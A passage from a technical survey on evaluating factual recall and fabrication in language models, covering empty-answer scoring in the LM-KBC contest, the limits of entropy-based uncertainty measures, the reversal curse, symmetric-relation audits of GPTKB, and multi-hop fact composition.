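LM-KBC has included relations with empty answers since its first edition in 2022, when five of the 12 relations had them. Alivanistos and colleagues, who won that year's open track, gave GPT-3 a few worked examples for each relation and compared two ways of indicating an empty answer, an empty list and the word "None". Using "None" instead of an empty list raised F1 from 0.59 to 0.77 for a company's parent organization, but lowered it from 0.82 to 0.78 for a person's place of death, a difference of only two people out of 50.

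The 2025 results show the third error more directly. One relation in the test, which included 100 people, was the city where a person died. The correct answer was empty if the person was still alive or the city was unknown. The published scores imply that an empty reply received perfect precision, and that any reply about a person with no recorded city received perfect recall.

Under these rules, if a model names a city for someone with none on record, precision and F1 are 0 but recall is 1. If it returns nothing for someone who does have a city on record, recall and F1 are 0 but precision is 1. In every other case all three scores are equal. Averaged over all people, recall minus F1 is therefore the share for whom the model named a city when none was on record, and precision minus F1 is the share for whom it returned nothing when a city was on record.

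| Method | F1 | Named a city when none was on record | Returned nothing when a city was on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organizers' baseline | 0.08 | 57 | 0 |
| LLM-as-a-Judge | 0.09 | 57 | 0 |
| Self-RAG and divide-and-conquer | 0.41 | 24 | 24 |
| Prompt optimization | 0.52 | 6 | 39 |
| Soft Thinking | 0.54 | 6 | 39 |
| Relation-wise self-consistency | 0.56 | 8 | 29 |

The scores also imply that 57 or 58 of the 100 people had no city on record. The baseline named a city for nearly all of them, though a few of those cities may be correct but missing from Wikidata. The better methods named a city for far fewer of these people, but mainly because they returned nothing for most people, including many who did have a city on record. No method named the right city for more than nine people.

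A program that returned nothing for everyone would have had an F1 of 0.57 or 0.58, higher than any team's score. A good score on a relation with many empty answers can therefore come from abstaining on nearly everything. To detect this, a tester should report results separately for subjects with and without an answer, and compare both results with those of a program that always returns nothing.

The same scoring makes older results for spouses hard to interpret. Nayak and Timmapathini (2023), in *LLM2KB*, built two systems that could consult Wikipedia passages. One had higher precision on spouses than the other (0.85 against 0.77) but lower recall (0.45 against 0.59). It may have named fewer false spouses, or it may have given an empty answer more often. These averages don't show how often either system named a spouse for someone who was single.

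The AKBC workshop, which now hosts the contest, kept the same six relations for the latest edition but allowed any open models with up to 32 billion parameters in total (AKBC, 2026). Teams still couldn't search for facts or train the models further. *REAP* (Bui, Do and Nguyen, 2026) used Mistral-Small-24B with separate instructions for each relation. The table compares its F1 scores with the best from any team in 2025.

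| Relation | Can the answer be empty? | Best score in 2025 | REAP in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Award winners | No | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Stock exchange a company trades on | Yes | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Countries with a shared land border | Yes | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Area of a place | No | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| Capacity of a venue | No | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| City of death | Yes | 0.56 | 0.53 |

City of death was the only relation on which REAP did worse than the best 2025 entry, even though REAP's model had three times as many parameters. The organizers had since corrected some areas in the data and accepted more alternative names, so the difference in models doesn't explain all the changes in the results. These aren't the best results of the year, since REAP didn't finish in the top three, according to AKBC's *11th Workshop on Automated Knowledge Base Construction* (2026).

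REAP makes the model consider whether a person is still alive before naming a city of death, and whether a company is private before naming a stock exchange. Without this step, its score on the development data fell from 0.50 to 0.36 for city of death and from 0.76 to 0.57 for stock exchanges.

However, REAP returns the same empty list when a person is alive and when the model lacks the place of death. That is fine for filling a database but not for measuring honesty, because a model that returns an empty list for a dead person because it lacks the fact has abstained, while a model that answers that the person is alive has made a false claim. A test of honesty should offer the model separate replies for "no such object exists" and "I don't know", then check the first against subjects for whom the truth is certain.

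### Why uncertainty measures can mislead

Many methods for detecting fabrication assume that a model spreads its probability over many answers when it doesn't know the right one, but this assumption fails when several answers are correct.

Suppose someone asks a model to name one permanent member of the UN Security Council, and it names each of the five members 20% of the time. They then ask which country the invented Tedoso Hall is in, and the model gives its default answer, the United States, 90% of the time and two other countries 5% of the time each.

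| | Security Council member | Country of Tedoso Hall |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | Five answers at 20% | 90%, 5% and 5% |
| Entropy in nats (using natural logarithms) | 1.61 | 0.39 |
| Effective number of answers | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| Chance that two replies agree | 20% | 82% |
| Correct answers | 100% | 0% |

Judged by entropy, the model that answers correctly looks less certain than the one that fabricates. If a developer made the model abstain whenever entropy exceeded 1, it would withhold the correct answers and give the fabricated ones. Grouping replies that mean the same thing doesn't help, because France and China are still different answers.

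Voting, in which a program asks the same question several times and keeps the most common answer, has a similar weakness. It would accept the United States as the location of Tedoso Hall because nearly every answer would be the same. Bui and colleagues left voting out of REAP partly because confident but wrong reasoning can dominate the vote.

In 2024, Yasin Abbasi Yadkori and others at Google DeepMind proposed a way to distinguish having many answers from not knowing. They put one possible answer into the prompt, ask the question again, and measure how much the second reply depends on the first. A model that knows all five council members can read that France is one answer and still give China as often as before. A model that is guessing is more likely to repeat what it has just read. The measure of this dependence is the mutual information between the two replies:

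I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here X is the first reply, Y is the second, H(Y) is the entropy of Y, and H(Y | X) is the entropy of Y that remains once X is known. If the second reply doesn't depend on the first, the mutual information is 0.

Suppose a guessing model also chooses evenly among five answers at first, but then repeats its first answer 80% of the time and gives each of the other four 5% of the time. The remaining entropy is 0.78, so the mutual information is 1.61 − 0.78 = 0.83. Entropy alone would be 1.61 for both models. In the DeepMind tests, this method did about as well as entropy on ordinary trivia questions, and better when the tests also included questions with many correct answers.

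The suppression that Yan and Jia describe could make the two models slightly harder to tell apart. A model that knows the council's members might avoid repeating France and choose with equal probability among the other four, which would make its second reply depend on its first. But the mutual information would be only ln 5 − ln 4 = 0.22, still far below that of the guessing model.

However, the method can't detect a strong default answer. Mutual information never exceeds the entropy of either reply, so it can't be more than 0.39 for Tedoso Hall. If the model gave the same three countries with the same probabilities whatever the prompt suggested, the mutual information would be 0, as it is for the model that knows the council.

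To detect default answers, a tester has to compare answers across subjects. If the model places most invented halls in the United States, the same answer for an obscure real hall is little evidence that it has learned anything about that hall. If its answer is Portugal for one hall and the United States for nearly all the others, something about that hall's name must have affected the answer, though perhaps only that the name looks Portuguese.

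## Symmetric and inverse relations

A language model trained on the sentence "Alice's husband is Bob" often can't answer who Bob's wife is, although a person who had read the sentence could. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) named this failure, in which training a model on "A is B" does not teach it "B is A". The model may then answer correctly when asked who Alice's husband is, but make up an answer when asked who Bob's wife is.

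Berglund and colleagues invented facts about fictitious celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on them. Thirty facts always appeared with the name first, thirty with the description first, and thirty in both orders, so that the model could learn that such facts are reversible. Each fact came in 30 wordings. The researchers then tested the model in both directions on the facts it had seen in only one order, using new wordings.

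| Order in the training text | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% correct | 0.0% correct |
| Description, then name | 96.7% correct | 0.1% correct |

The 50.0% is lower than the 96.7% partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. For reversed questions, the model gave the right name no higher probability than a random name from the same set, so it had not partly learned the reverse. Larger models and different training settings didn't help. But the failure affects only facts learned in training, and when the prompt contains "A is B", a model such as GPT-4 can easily infer "B is A".

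In a second experiment, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name a parent of real celebrities. It answered correctly 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 parent-child pairs. When given the parent and asked for the child, it succeeded for only 33% of these pairs, even though one correct answer in ten attempts was enough. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but failed to name him as her son.

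This comparison probably exaggerates the asymmetry, because the sample contains only pairs for which GPT-4 had named the parent and leaves out pairs for which it could name only the child. Some failures may also have been refusals to discuss private individuals, although Llama models not trained to refuse such questions were also much better at naming parents than children. Because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on, Berglund and colleagues call their conclusions from this experiment tentative.

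### Why training works in one direction

A language model learns by predicting the next word from the words before it. If each name is one word, training on "Alice's husband is Bob" raises the product

P(Alice) × P(husband | Alice) × P(Bob | Alice, husband)

The probability of "Alice" after "Bob's wife is" doesn't appear in this product, so the sentence doesn't directly train it. A model could still find the answer by checking the probability it assigns to "Bob" as the husband of each woman it has learned about. But ordinary training doesn't teach it to run this search before answering.

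*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a simplified one-layer model trained on a relation in one direction does not learn the reverse. The model's weights link each name in a question to each possible answer. Training on sentences that name each woman's husband strengthens her link to him, but each man's link to his own wife ends up with the same weight as his links to the other women. After "Bob's wife is", the model therefore scores all the women's names equally, which fits what Berglund and colleagues measured in GPT-3.

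A model in this state has no more basis for naming Bob's wife than for naming an invented man's wife, but it has seen Bob's name in training. In Anthropic's account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, recognizing a name switches off the model's tendency to decline. If the same is true of other models, reversed questions could produce more fabrications than questions about people whose names the model doesn't recognize. Berglund and colleagues measured only correct answers, so their results can't confirm this.

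### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to add the missing direction to the training data. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once as written and once with the word order reversed but names kept intact. This greatly improved results on reversal tasks.

Another method trains the model to restore hidden words. For the fact "A > B", the model receives "[blank] > B" and must write out "A > B", which trains it to predict A from B. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that this raised accuracy on reversed facts about fictional celebrities to 45.0% in Gemma-3 4B. BERT, which reads text in both directions, reached 86.4%. When the researchers never hid A, accuracy fell to 0% in both models.

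Neither model seemed to store a fact once and use it in both directions. The internal vectors for a fact and its reverse were far apart. In the Gemma model, a simple classifier given the step from one fact's vector to another's couldn't distinguish a reversed fact from an unrelated one. Training had apparently added a second memory, though this test could have missed a more complicated link between the two.

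Ma and colleagues found a method that requires fewer resources and doesn't involve training the model on reversed facts. They added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which contain no information about marriages, and a one-billion-parameter model then answered about 50% of reversed questions correctly, up from almost none. In their simplified model, these sentences strengthen the link from each name to itself, and the simplest set of weights that fits both these sentences and the ones about marriages also links Bob to Alice.

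Their proof covers inverse relations, such as husband and wife, but not symmetric ones. It assumes that a relation and its inverse have opposite vectors. A symmetric relation would then have a zero vector, as in TransE, and the simplified model couldn't distinguish "spouse of" from "name of".

### Reversed questions in newer models

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One fact was that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A direct question gives the name that comes first in the article and asks for the later one, and a reverse question does the opposite. The researchers also checked whether each model could complete the fact when given the article's preceding text, and compared the two directions only on facts the model could complete this way.

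Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5 could recall 82.9% of these facts from direct questions and 74% from reverse ones. All the other models except Gemini 2.5 Flash were also worse at reverse questions. The gap is much smaller than in the experiments with invented facts, perhaps because the training text states many Wikipedia facts in both orders. When GPT-5 reasoned before answering, its gap shrank from 9 percentage points to 2.

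In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the models they were easier. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models hold the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one. The models could also produce these results if they held the association in only one direction. With Oasis among the options, a model can check whether Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, which is the direction it learned. Reasoning may help in the same way, by letting the model list several bands and check each one.

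Under either explanation, the model has the fact, so a wrong answer to the reverse question comes from faulty memory, not fabrication. Most failures were probably wrong answers, since fewer than 5% of replies were partly correct, unattempted or impossible to grade. A tester who asks only the reverse question, even repeatedly, could conclude that the model lacks the fact, so it is worth asking the question in both directions before labeling an error on a symmetric or inverse relation.

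### An audit of 100 million triples

The largest set of evidence on symmetry comes from GPTKB v1.5, a knowledge graph built entirely from answers by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) first asked the model for triples about Vannevar Bush, an American engineer, then about every named person, place or thing in its answers, and repeated this through ten rounds. The process took 18 days, cost $14,136 in fees, and produced 100 million triples about 6.1 million entities. A program then merged relations with similar names.

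The graph contains many errors. An automatic check against web pages judged 75.5% of 1,000 triples true and 19.5% false, and a manual check of 100 found 75% true and 14% false. Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, collected 50 triples that they couldn't verify and sorted them by cause:

- 32 had a wrong object, usually something related to the right one. For example, the model gave William McKinley as the current representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district, when he had represented the 17th in the nineteenth century.
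- Nine had a subject that was obscure, ambiguous or nonexistent.
- Nine had a dubious relation, probably because the program had merged relations that differ in meaning.

Most of these errors are therefore about real subjects. McKinley did represent a district in Ohio, so that answer is closer to the errors that Cheang and colleagues traced to familiar associations than to an invented name.

Ghosh and colleagues then counted how many triples of symmetric relations also appeared in reverse. Sibling was the most complete relation, at 23%, followed by spouse, at 16%. To check whether the model had merely left the missing triples out of its lists, they took 100 spouse triples without a reverse and asked GPT-4.1 for it. The model gave the expected name in 9% of cases and an empty answer in 13%, and they counted the remaining 78% as hallucinations.

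If the model could supply 9% of all the missing counterparts, the share of original spouse triples with a counterpart would rise from 16% to about 24%. Omissions from lists therefore explain only a small part of the asymmetry.

The fabrication rate is at most 78 ÷ (78 + 13), or 86%, for several reasons. If spouse triples are wrong as often as other triples in the graph, the expected name was false in roughly 14 to 20 of the 100 cases. The model would also have failed if it named a different real spouse of someone who had married twice, and it might have failed if it used another version of the right name, because GPTKB v1.5 identifies people only by name. The sample also includes only cases where the model had already left out the counterpart, so the rate for all married people is probably lower.

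### Does the model fail to understand symmetry?

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the model "cannot judge relation symmetry". But naming a person's spouse requires remembering the particular marriage as well as knowing that marriage is symmetric. They could have tested only the knowledge of symmetry by stating one person's spouse in the prompt and asking for the other's. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4, an older model, could reverse statements in its prompt, so GPT-4.1 would very likely pass this test.

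Lack of exposure is a more plausible explanation. GPTKB v1.5 includes many people only because they are related to someone better known. When a spouse triple has no counterpart, the missing triple is therefore often the one whose subject is the less famous partner.

*Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in OLMo 2. The researchers counted how often each person's name occurs in the model's public training text, then asked the model yes-or-no questions about real couples, such as "Is Ann married to Ben?", with the names in both orders. The table shows how often the 32-billion-parameter version answered yes when at least one partner's name occurred 100,000 times or more.

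| Mentions of the other partner | Couples | Yes, with the famous partner first | Yes, with the other partner first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 1,005 | 70.9% | 45.0% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 1,141 | 76.8% | 58.9% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 858 | 75.2% | 66.2% |
| At least 100,000 | 700 | 66.6% | 67.3% |

In the last row both partners are famous, so the columns show the database order and its reverse. The gap shrinks as the other partner becomes better known, and vanishes when both are famous. If the model didn't represent marriage as symmetric, the order should matter for famous couples too. The gap followed a similar pattern for siblings and twinned towns, though the differences were small for places that share a border.

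He and colleagues suggest that famous people usually come first in sentences about them and their relatives. An article about an actor may say whom she married, but few texts begin with her husband. Since a fact about an obscure person is likely to appear in only one order, obscurity and the reversal curse are largely compatible explanations.

This evidence has two weaknesses. Because He and colleagues asked only about real couples, a greater tendency to say yes when a famous name comes first would look like better recognition. Equal totals for famous couples also don't show that the model gave the same answer in both orders for each couple, since it could say yes to one couple only when the husband comes first and to another only when the wife does.

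### Changing one thing at a time

Reversing a question can change three things at once. "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" names a famous person and has one right answer. "Who are Mary Lee Pfeiffer's children?" names an obscure person, may have several right answers, and may reverse the order in which the training text states the fact. A drop in accuracy between the two questions could come from any of these changes.

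Spouses remove most of the difference in cardinality, because a person usually has one at a time. He and colleagues' yes-or-no questions avoid the problem entirely, but they can't measure fabrication, because the question supplies the name. To measure fabrication, a tester needs open questions about facts whose place in the training text is known. One way is to invent people and fine-tune a model on sentences about them, as Berglund and colleagues did, with three separate sets of facts:

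| What changes | Training text | Questions to compare | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | State each marriage in one order only, chosen at random, and mention all the people equally often | Spouse of the partner named first and of the partner named second | Popularity, and one spouse each |
| Popularity | State each marriage equally often in both orders, then add 50 sentences about one partner's job and home town | Spouse of the partner with extra sentences and of the other partner | Direction, and one spouse each |
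| Cardinality | Always name the mother before the child, and give half the mothers one child and half three | Children of mothers with one child and of mothers with three | Direction, and popularity if extra sentences even out the mentions |

The tester should also include people who appear in the text as often as the others but whose marriages it never mentions. Any spouse the model names for them is fabricated. Suppose the model names a spouse for 60% of these people, and a wrong spouse for 60% of the people whose marriage the text states only from the spouse's side. Then learning the fact in one direction did nothing to prevent fabrication in the other. If the model abstained or gave the right name more often for the second group, some of what it learned would have transferred to the other direction.

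Fine-tuning only approximates ordinary training, in which a fact appears over months among trillions of other words, and it may change how readily the model abstains. A tester could check the results on real couples with an open model such as OLMo 2, choosing couples whose two names occur about equally often and searching the training text for which partner it names first when it states each marriage.

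### Symmetry as a consistency check

A symmetric relation, such as marriage, lets a tester check a model's answers in one direction against its answers in the other. *Rethinking Language Models as Symbolic Knowledge Graphs* (2023) introduced a score that divides the number of pairs a model retrieves in both directions by the number it retrieves in at least one. If a model gets both directions right for 30 couples, one direction for 20 and neither for 50, the score is 30 ÷ 50, or 60%. Leaving out the last 50 couples keeps gaps in the model's overall knowledge from lowering the score. But the score doesn't show whether the model abstained or made up a name in the direction it missed, so a tester has to record that separately.

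A similar check works without reference answers. A tester asks the model who Ann's husband is, then asks in a new conversation who is married to the man it named. In the same conversation, the model could just reverse its earlier answer. If the model made up the husband, it will rarely name Ann in the second conversation.

However, true answers often fail this check too. Suppose that 75 of every 100 spouse triples in GPTKB v1.5 are true, as in the whole graph, and that the 16 with a counterpart are all true. Deleting every triple without a counterpart would remove the 25 that are false or doubtful, but also 59 of the 75 true ones. An answer that leads back to Ann is therefore good evidence that the model has learned the marriage, but one that doesn't is only weak evidence of fabrication, especially if the husband is obscure.

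For inverse relations, the return question has to use the right inverse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that swapping the names may produce a claim that doesn't follow from the original fact. The inverse of "Tom's mother is Mary" is "Mary's child is Tom", not "Mary's mother is Tom". GPTKB v1.5 contains a similar mistake because its program merged "founder" with "founder of". A company and its founder can therefore each appear as the other's founder, which makes the relation look symmetric. If the inverse allows several answers, a tester should ask for all of them and check whether the original subject is among them.

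### GPTKB 2.0

GPTKB 2.0, a newer graph built from GPT-5.1, is much more accurate. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, August 2026) reports that it has 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million entities. People judged 94.5% of 200 triples true, and an automatic check judged 92.8% of 1,000 true. The companion paper on the graph's website, *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026), reports that the automatic figure fell to 80% when the checker didn't see a description of the subject.

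Neither paper reports how often symmetric triples appear in both directions. High precision doesn't show that they do, because a graph that listed every marriage only once, from the famous partner's side, could still be 100% precise.

Anyone can count the pairs through the public query page, and GPTKB 2.0 removes one source of error by giving each person an identifier that covers different versions of their name. But the researchers asked GPT-5.1 for facts about only around 1 million of the 1.6 million entities, so a spouse among the rest can't have a triple leading back to their partner. A fair count would include only couples where the model was asked about both partners.

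Even then, a high figure wouldn't show that GPT-5.1 can recall a marriage when asked about either spouse. Before asking about a new person, the program has the model write a one-sentence description of them, using the triple in which they first appeared. The description of someone known mainly as a senator's husband may well mention the senator. The next prompt includes this description, so the model could take the reverse triple from it rather than from memory.

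Giordano, Hu and Razniewski (*GPTKB Studio*, 2026) released a tool in November 2026 that builds such graphs from any model on a chosen topic, so that models can be compared. The tool uses descriptions in the same way and doesn't explore people outside the topic. Giordano and colleagues caution that such a graph is only a lower bound on what a model knows. To find out whether a missing triple reflects missing knowledge, a tester still has to ask the model directly, giving only the person's name and allowing it to answer that it doesn't know.

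## Facts inferred by combining two relations

A language model can correctly state a fact that was not in its training data. If it has learned that Steven Spielberg directed *Jaws* and that Spielberg was born in 1946, it can infer when the director of *Jaws* was born. It can also infer that someone born in Lyon is French. The first inference is safe for any film with one director, but the second can be wrong because not everyone born in France is French.

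A model can get a composed relation wrong in two ways. It may have learned both component facts but fail to combine them, or it may combine them using a rule that usually holds but fails for this subject, and confidently state a plausible falsehood.

### Knowing both facts but not the answer

In 2022, Ofir Press and others described a "compositionality gap" in OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The gap is how often a model gets a two-step question wrong when it can answer both steps separately.

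Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, found the same gap in newer models. Averaged over two factual tasks (the capital of the country a park is in, and the birth year of a book's author) and two involving translation or arithmetic, the gap fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% in the largest, with no improvement between 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Reasoning before answering narrowed the gap, which was 49% for GPT-4o but 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model from the same period. The prompts showed ten examples instead of asking a question in words, so some errors may come from inferring the wrong task from the examples.

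Combining facts is much harder for a model that has to answer immediately. Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, turned off reasoning in three large open models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, and asked them questions built from Wikidata. They used only questions whose component facts the model could recall separately. The models correctly answered 37% to 64% of two-step questions from memory, and at most 12% of those with four or more steps. When the prompt stated the facts, under invented names and among 16 similar chains, the models answered every two-step question correctly. This difference probably explains part of the benefit of written reasoning, because once a model has written "Spielberg", it can start the second step from a name in the text.

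*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tested closed models on questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Without written reasoning, GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of two-step questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. On three-step questions, the figures were 3.9%, 7% and 34%. Always giving the most likely answer would have scored below 5% on each type of question.

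Adding the numbers 1 to 300 after the question raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 46% to 60%. The numbers give the model more room to compute but no information. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, so Greenblatt had to suppress it indirectly and warns of a small chance that some reasoning went undetected. Google and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which may do better, although Claude Opus 4.5 did worse on this test than the older Opus 4.

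When small models fail to combine two facts, they often give the intermediate answer instead of the final one. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 20 two-step questions. The models could recall nearly every component fact, but each answered only 11 or 12 of the combined questions correctly. A typical error was "Denmark" as the capital of Hamlet's country. That answer is wrong, but it isn't a fabrication, because the model could recall the facts it needed.

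A tester should therefore ask about each step separately. Suppose a model correctly names the directors of 80 out of 100 films and gives the right birth years for 90% of those directors. It has both facts for 72 films. If it combines them successfully 60% of the time, it gets about 43 birth years right. Of the other 57 films, about 29 are failures to combine the facts and 28 are cases where at least one fact is missing. Only those 28 belong in the fabrication rate, but a tester who asked just the combined question might count all 57.

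Missing the first fact can lead to a misleading fabrication. A model that hasn't learned who directed a film may substitute a famous director who didn't make it and give that person's true birth year.

### Why stored facts don't combine

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer model on invented facts. The training data included every fact on its own, but only some as part of two-step questions. The model learned to answer new two-step questions if the second fact had been the second step of a training question, but its accuracy stayed near chance if that fact had appeared only on its own.

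Their explanation depends on the order of the layers. To find the birth year of the director of *Jaws*, a model first identifies Spielberg in its lower layers and then has to look up his birth year in its upper layers. But when the model learns that year from a sentence about Spielberg, the lower layers do the lookup. The upper layers learn only to turn the answer into a word, so they can't look up the year.

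If this is right, running the same layers twice should help, because it gives the lower layers a second pass, and it did help in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. However, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found that a standard model and two designs that repeat layers answered almost no questions whose middle entity had never appeared in a two-step training example. Some of their own designs solved these questions when trained to predict only the answer. When they trained these designs to predict every word, as language models do, accuracy rose and then fell.

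Other experiments also suggest that a model needs practice with a fact in combination:

- In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), small models answered 93% to 94% of one-step questions about certain people, but only 1% of two-step questions if those people had never appeared in combined facts. A sixfold increase in model size made no difference.
- In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models including GPT-4o could not combine two invented facts learned in fine-tuning, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. Ordinary text may already have given them practice with the real fact.
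- *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models on ordinary text and asked simple two-step questions about birth years. Most models were near random guessing, and only the largest, with 8 billion parameters, reached about 50%. On the one-step version, every model scored at least 99%.

### Shortcuts and reversed steps

A model can answer correctly without combining the two relations. For example, a model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born could answer "the United States" because her name often appears near that country's, or because it is a common answer. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, therefore exclude questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

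Even without such a coincidence, a model may skip the middle step. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the middle entity in the internal activity of a small Llama model. When the model had to give the Spanish for a word's opposite, they could see the English opposite before the Spanish word. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, they found no sign of the director, even when the year was right. Models tended to skip the middle step when a single fixed shift, as in TransE, turned subjects into answers fairly well.

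In *STRESSEVAL*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) define two errors a tester could look for in multi-step questions. In "path confusion", a model follows a shorter chain of relations that doesn't match the question. For example, when asked who has a relative working at City Hall, it names someone who merely met a City Hall employee. In "relation directionality confusion", the model reads a relation backwards. When asked for the mother of Ann's husband, it might name his daughter.

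The benchmark's results don't show how common these errors are when models rely on memory. The relevant questions supply a graph of invented facts that contains the answer, so a wrong answer means the model misread the graph. These questions also mix path and direction errors with five other types, such as ignoring a date. Ten models scored between 44% and 55% on this mixture, but Chen and colleagues built the questions from cases that GPT-5.2 had already got wrong.

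### A rule that usually holds

Suppose that 90% of people have the nationality of their birth country, and that a model has learned where 1,000 people were born but not their nationalities. The table compares what the model could do.

| Approach | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the rule to everyone | 900 | 100 | 0 |
| Abstain on 100 people chosen at random | 810 | 90 | 100 |
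| Abstain if the chance of being right is below 95% | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Learn the nationalities of 40 exceptions, then apply the rule to the rest | 940 | 60 | 0 |

If the model applies the rule to everyone, it is wrong about one person in ten and cannot tell which ones. Even perfectly calibrated confidence would not help, because it would be 90% for every person, and a threshold would accept either all 1,000 answers or none. To find the exceptions, the model needs more information about each person, such as the parents' nationality.

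These errors are overconfident inferences, not fabrications. But a model can also learn a rule that has no basis, and answers it derives from such a rule are fabrications.

### How learning one fact changes another

Peng, An and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Correlation in LM's Compositional Generalization and Hallucination*, studied what a model infers from a newly learned fact. They gave Llama 3 models two unfinished sentences, "X lives in the city of" and "X lives in the country of", with thousands of words in place of X. For each word, they recorded the model's scores for possible cities and countries. They fitted an affine map that predicts the country scores from the city scores.

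This map shows how a change in one answer might affect another, unlike the maps used to measure relational linearity. If a high score for Paris goes with a high score for France, training the model to output Paris as the city where someone lives should also make it more likely to output France as the country where that person lives.

To test this, Peng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on new facts of one kind and checked its answers about related facts.

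| Learned → tested | Correlation between predicted and actual scores | Correct inferences | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| City → country | 0.89 | 53.7% | 0.8% |
| Chief executive → company | 0.55 | 4.3% | 1.0% |
| Fruit of the same color → color | 0.48 | 11.6% | 6.7% |
| X + 1 → X + 2 | 0.93 | 0.0% | 9.1% |

A strong correlation helped only if the map linked the right answers. In arithmetic, it mostly linked each number to itself, so a model that learned "X + 1 = 5" tended to answer 5 for X + 2 as well. The map for cities and countries also had errors, such as linking Indianapolis more strongly to India than to the United States. A model taught that someone lived in Indianapolis then placed that person in India.

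This error differs from missing an exception to a good rule. Everyone who lives in Indianapolis lives in the United States, so the model had learned a false link, perhaps because the two names look alike. The link was visible in the map before training. A developer of an open model could use such maps to find facts likely to have false side effects. However, a strong link to the right answer didn't guarantee a correct inference. The model inferred Sweden from Helsinki, despite a strong link to Finland, because it was much more likely to output "Sweden" in general.

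### One mechanism for inference and fabrication

In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that models learn true and baseless rules in the same way. They invented 100 people and divided them into five groups of 20. Everyone in a group shared two facts, such as living in Paris and speaking French. They trained five models on both facts for four people in each group, but on only the first fact for the other 16. They then tested whether the models would infer the second fact for those 16.

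The pairs matched the real world in one set and were arbitrary in the others. For example, everyone born in Brazil might write computer code in Assembly. The table shows the average rank of the answer that followed the pattern, where 0 means that the model ranked it first. A model that had learned only the right type of answer, such as a language, and ranked the five options at random would average 2.

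| Model | City and its real language | City and a wrong language | Country and programming language | Profession and disliked color | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

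The models inferred the real languages almost perfectly. They also learned many of the arbitrary rules from four examples, with an average rank below 1 in half of the 20 cases. In three cases they did no better than guessing. These results may overstate the effect, because Huang and colleagues tried six training speeds for each model and pair and reported the one at which the model best followed the pattern.

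They also ran the test on 500 real people, pairing ten birthplaces with ten sports at random. The average ranks ranged from 0.68 to 3.30, compared with 4.5 for guessing among the ten sports. However, the result for Llama varied widely between runs.

Their mathematical argument concerns a simplified one-layer model. Let m be the number of people per group for whom training includes both facts, and n the number for whom it includes only the first. The model's score for the answer that follows the pattern exceeds its score for any other answer by at least

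min(√(m/n), 1)

With four people and 16, the margin is at least √(4/16) = 0.5, and even one example makes it positive. The formula doesn't depend on whether the first fact causes the second, so the model learns "people in Paris speak French" and "people in Paris write Java" equally well. The model learns these rules because training favors weights that fit the data with a few shared patterns, and one pattern per city is simpler than a separate entry for each person. TransE also applies a rule after one example, but because of its formula rather than its training.

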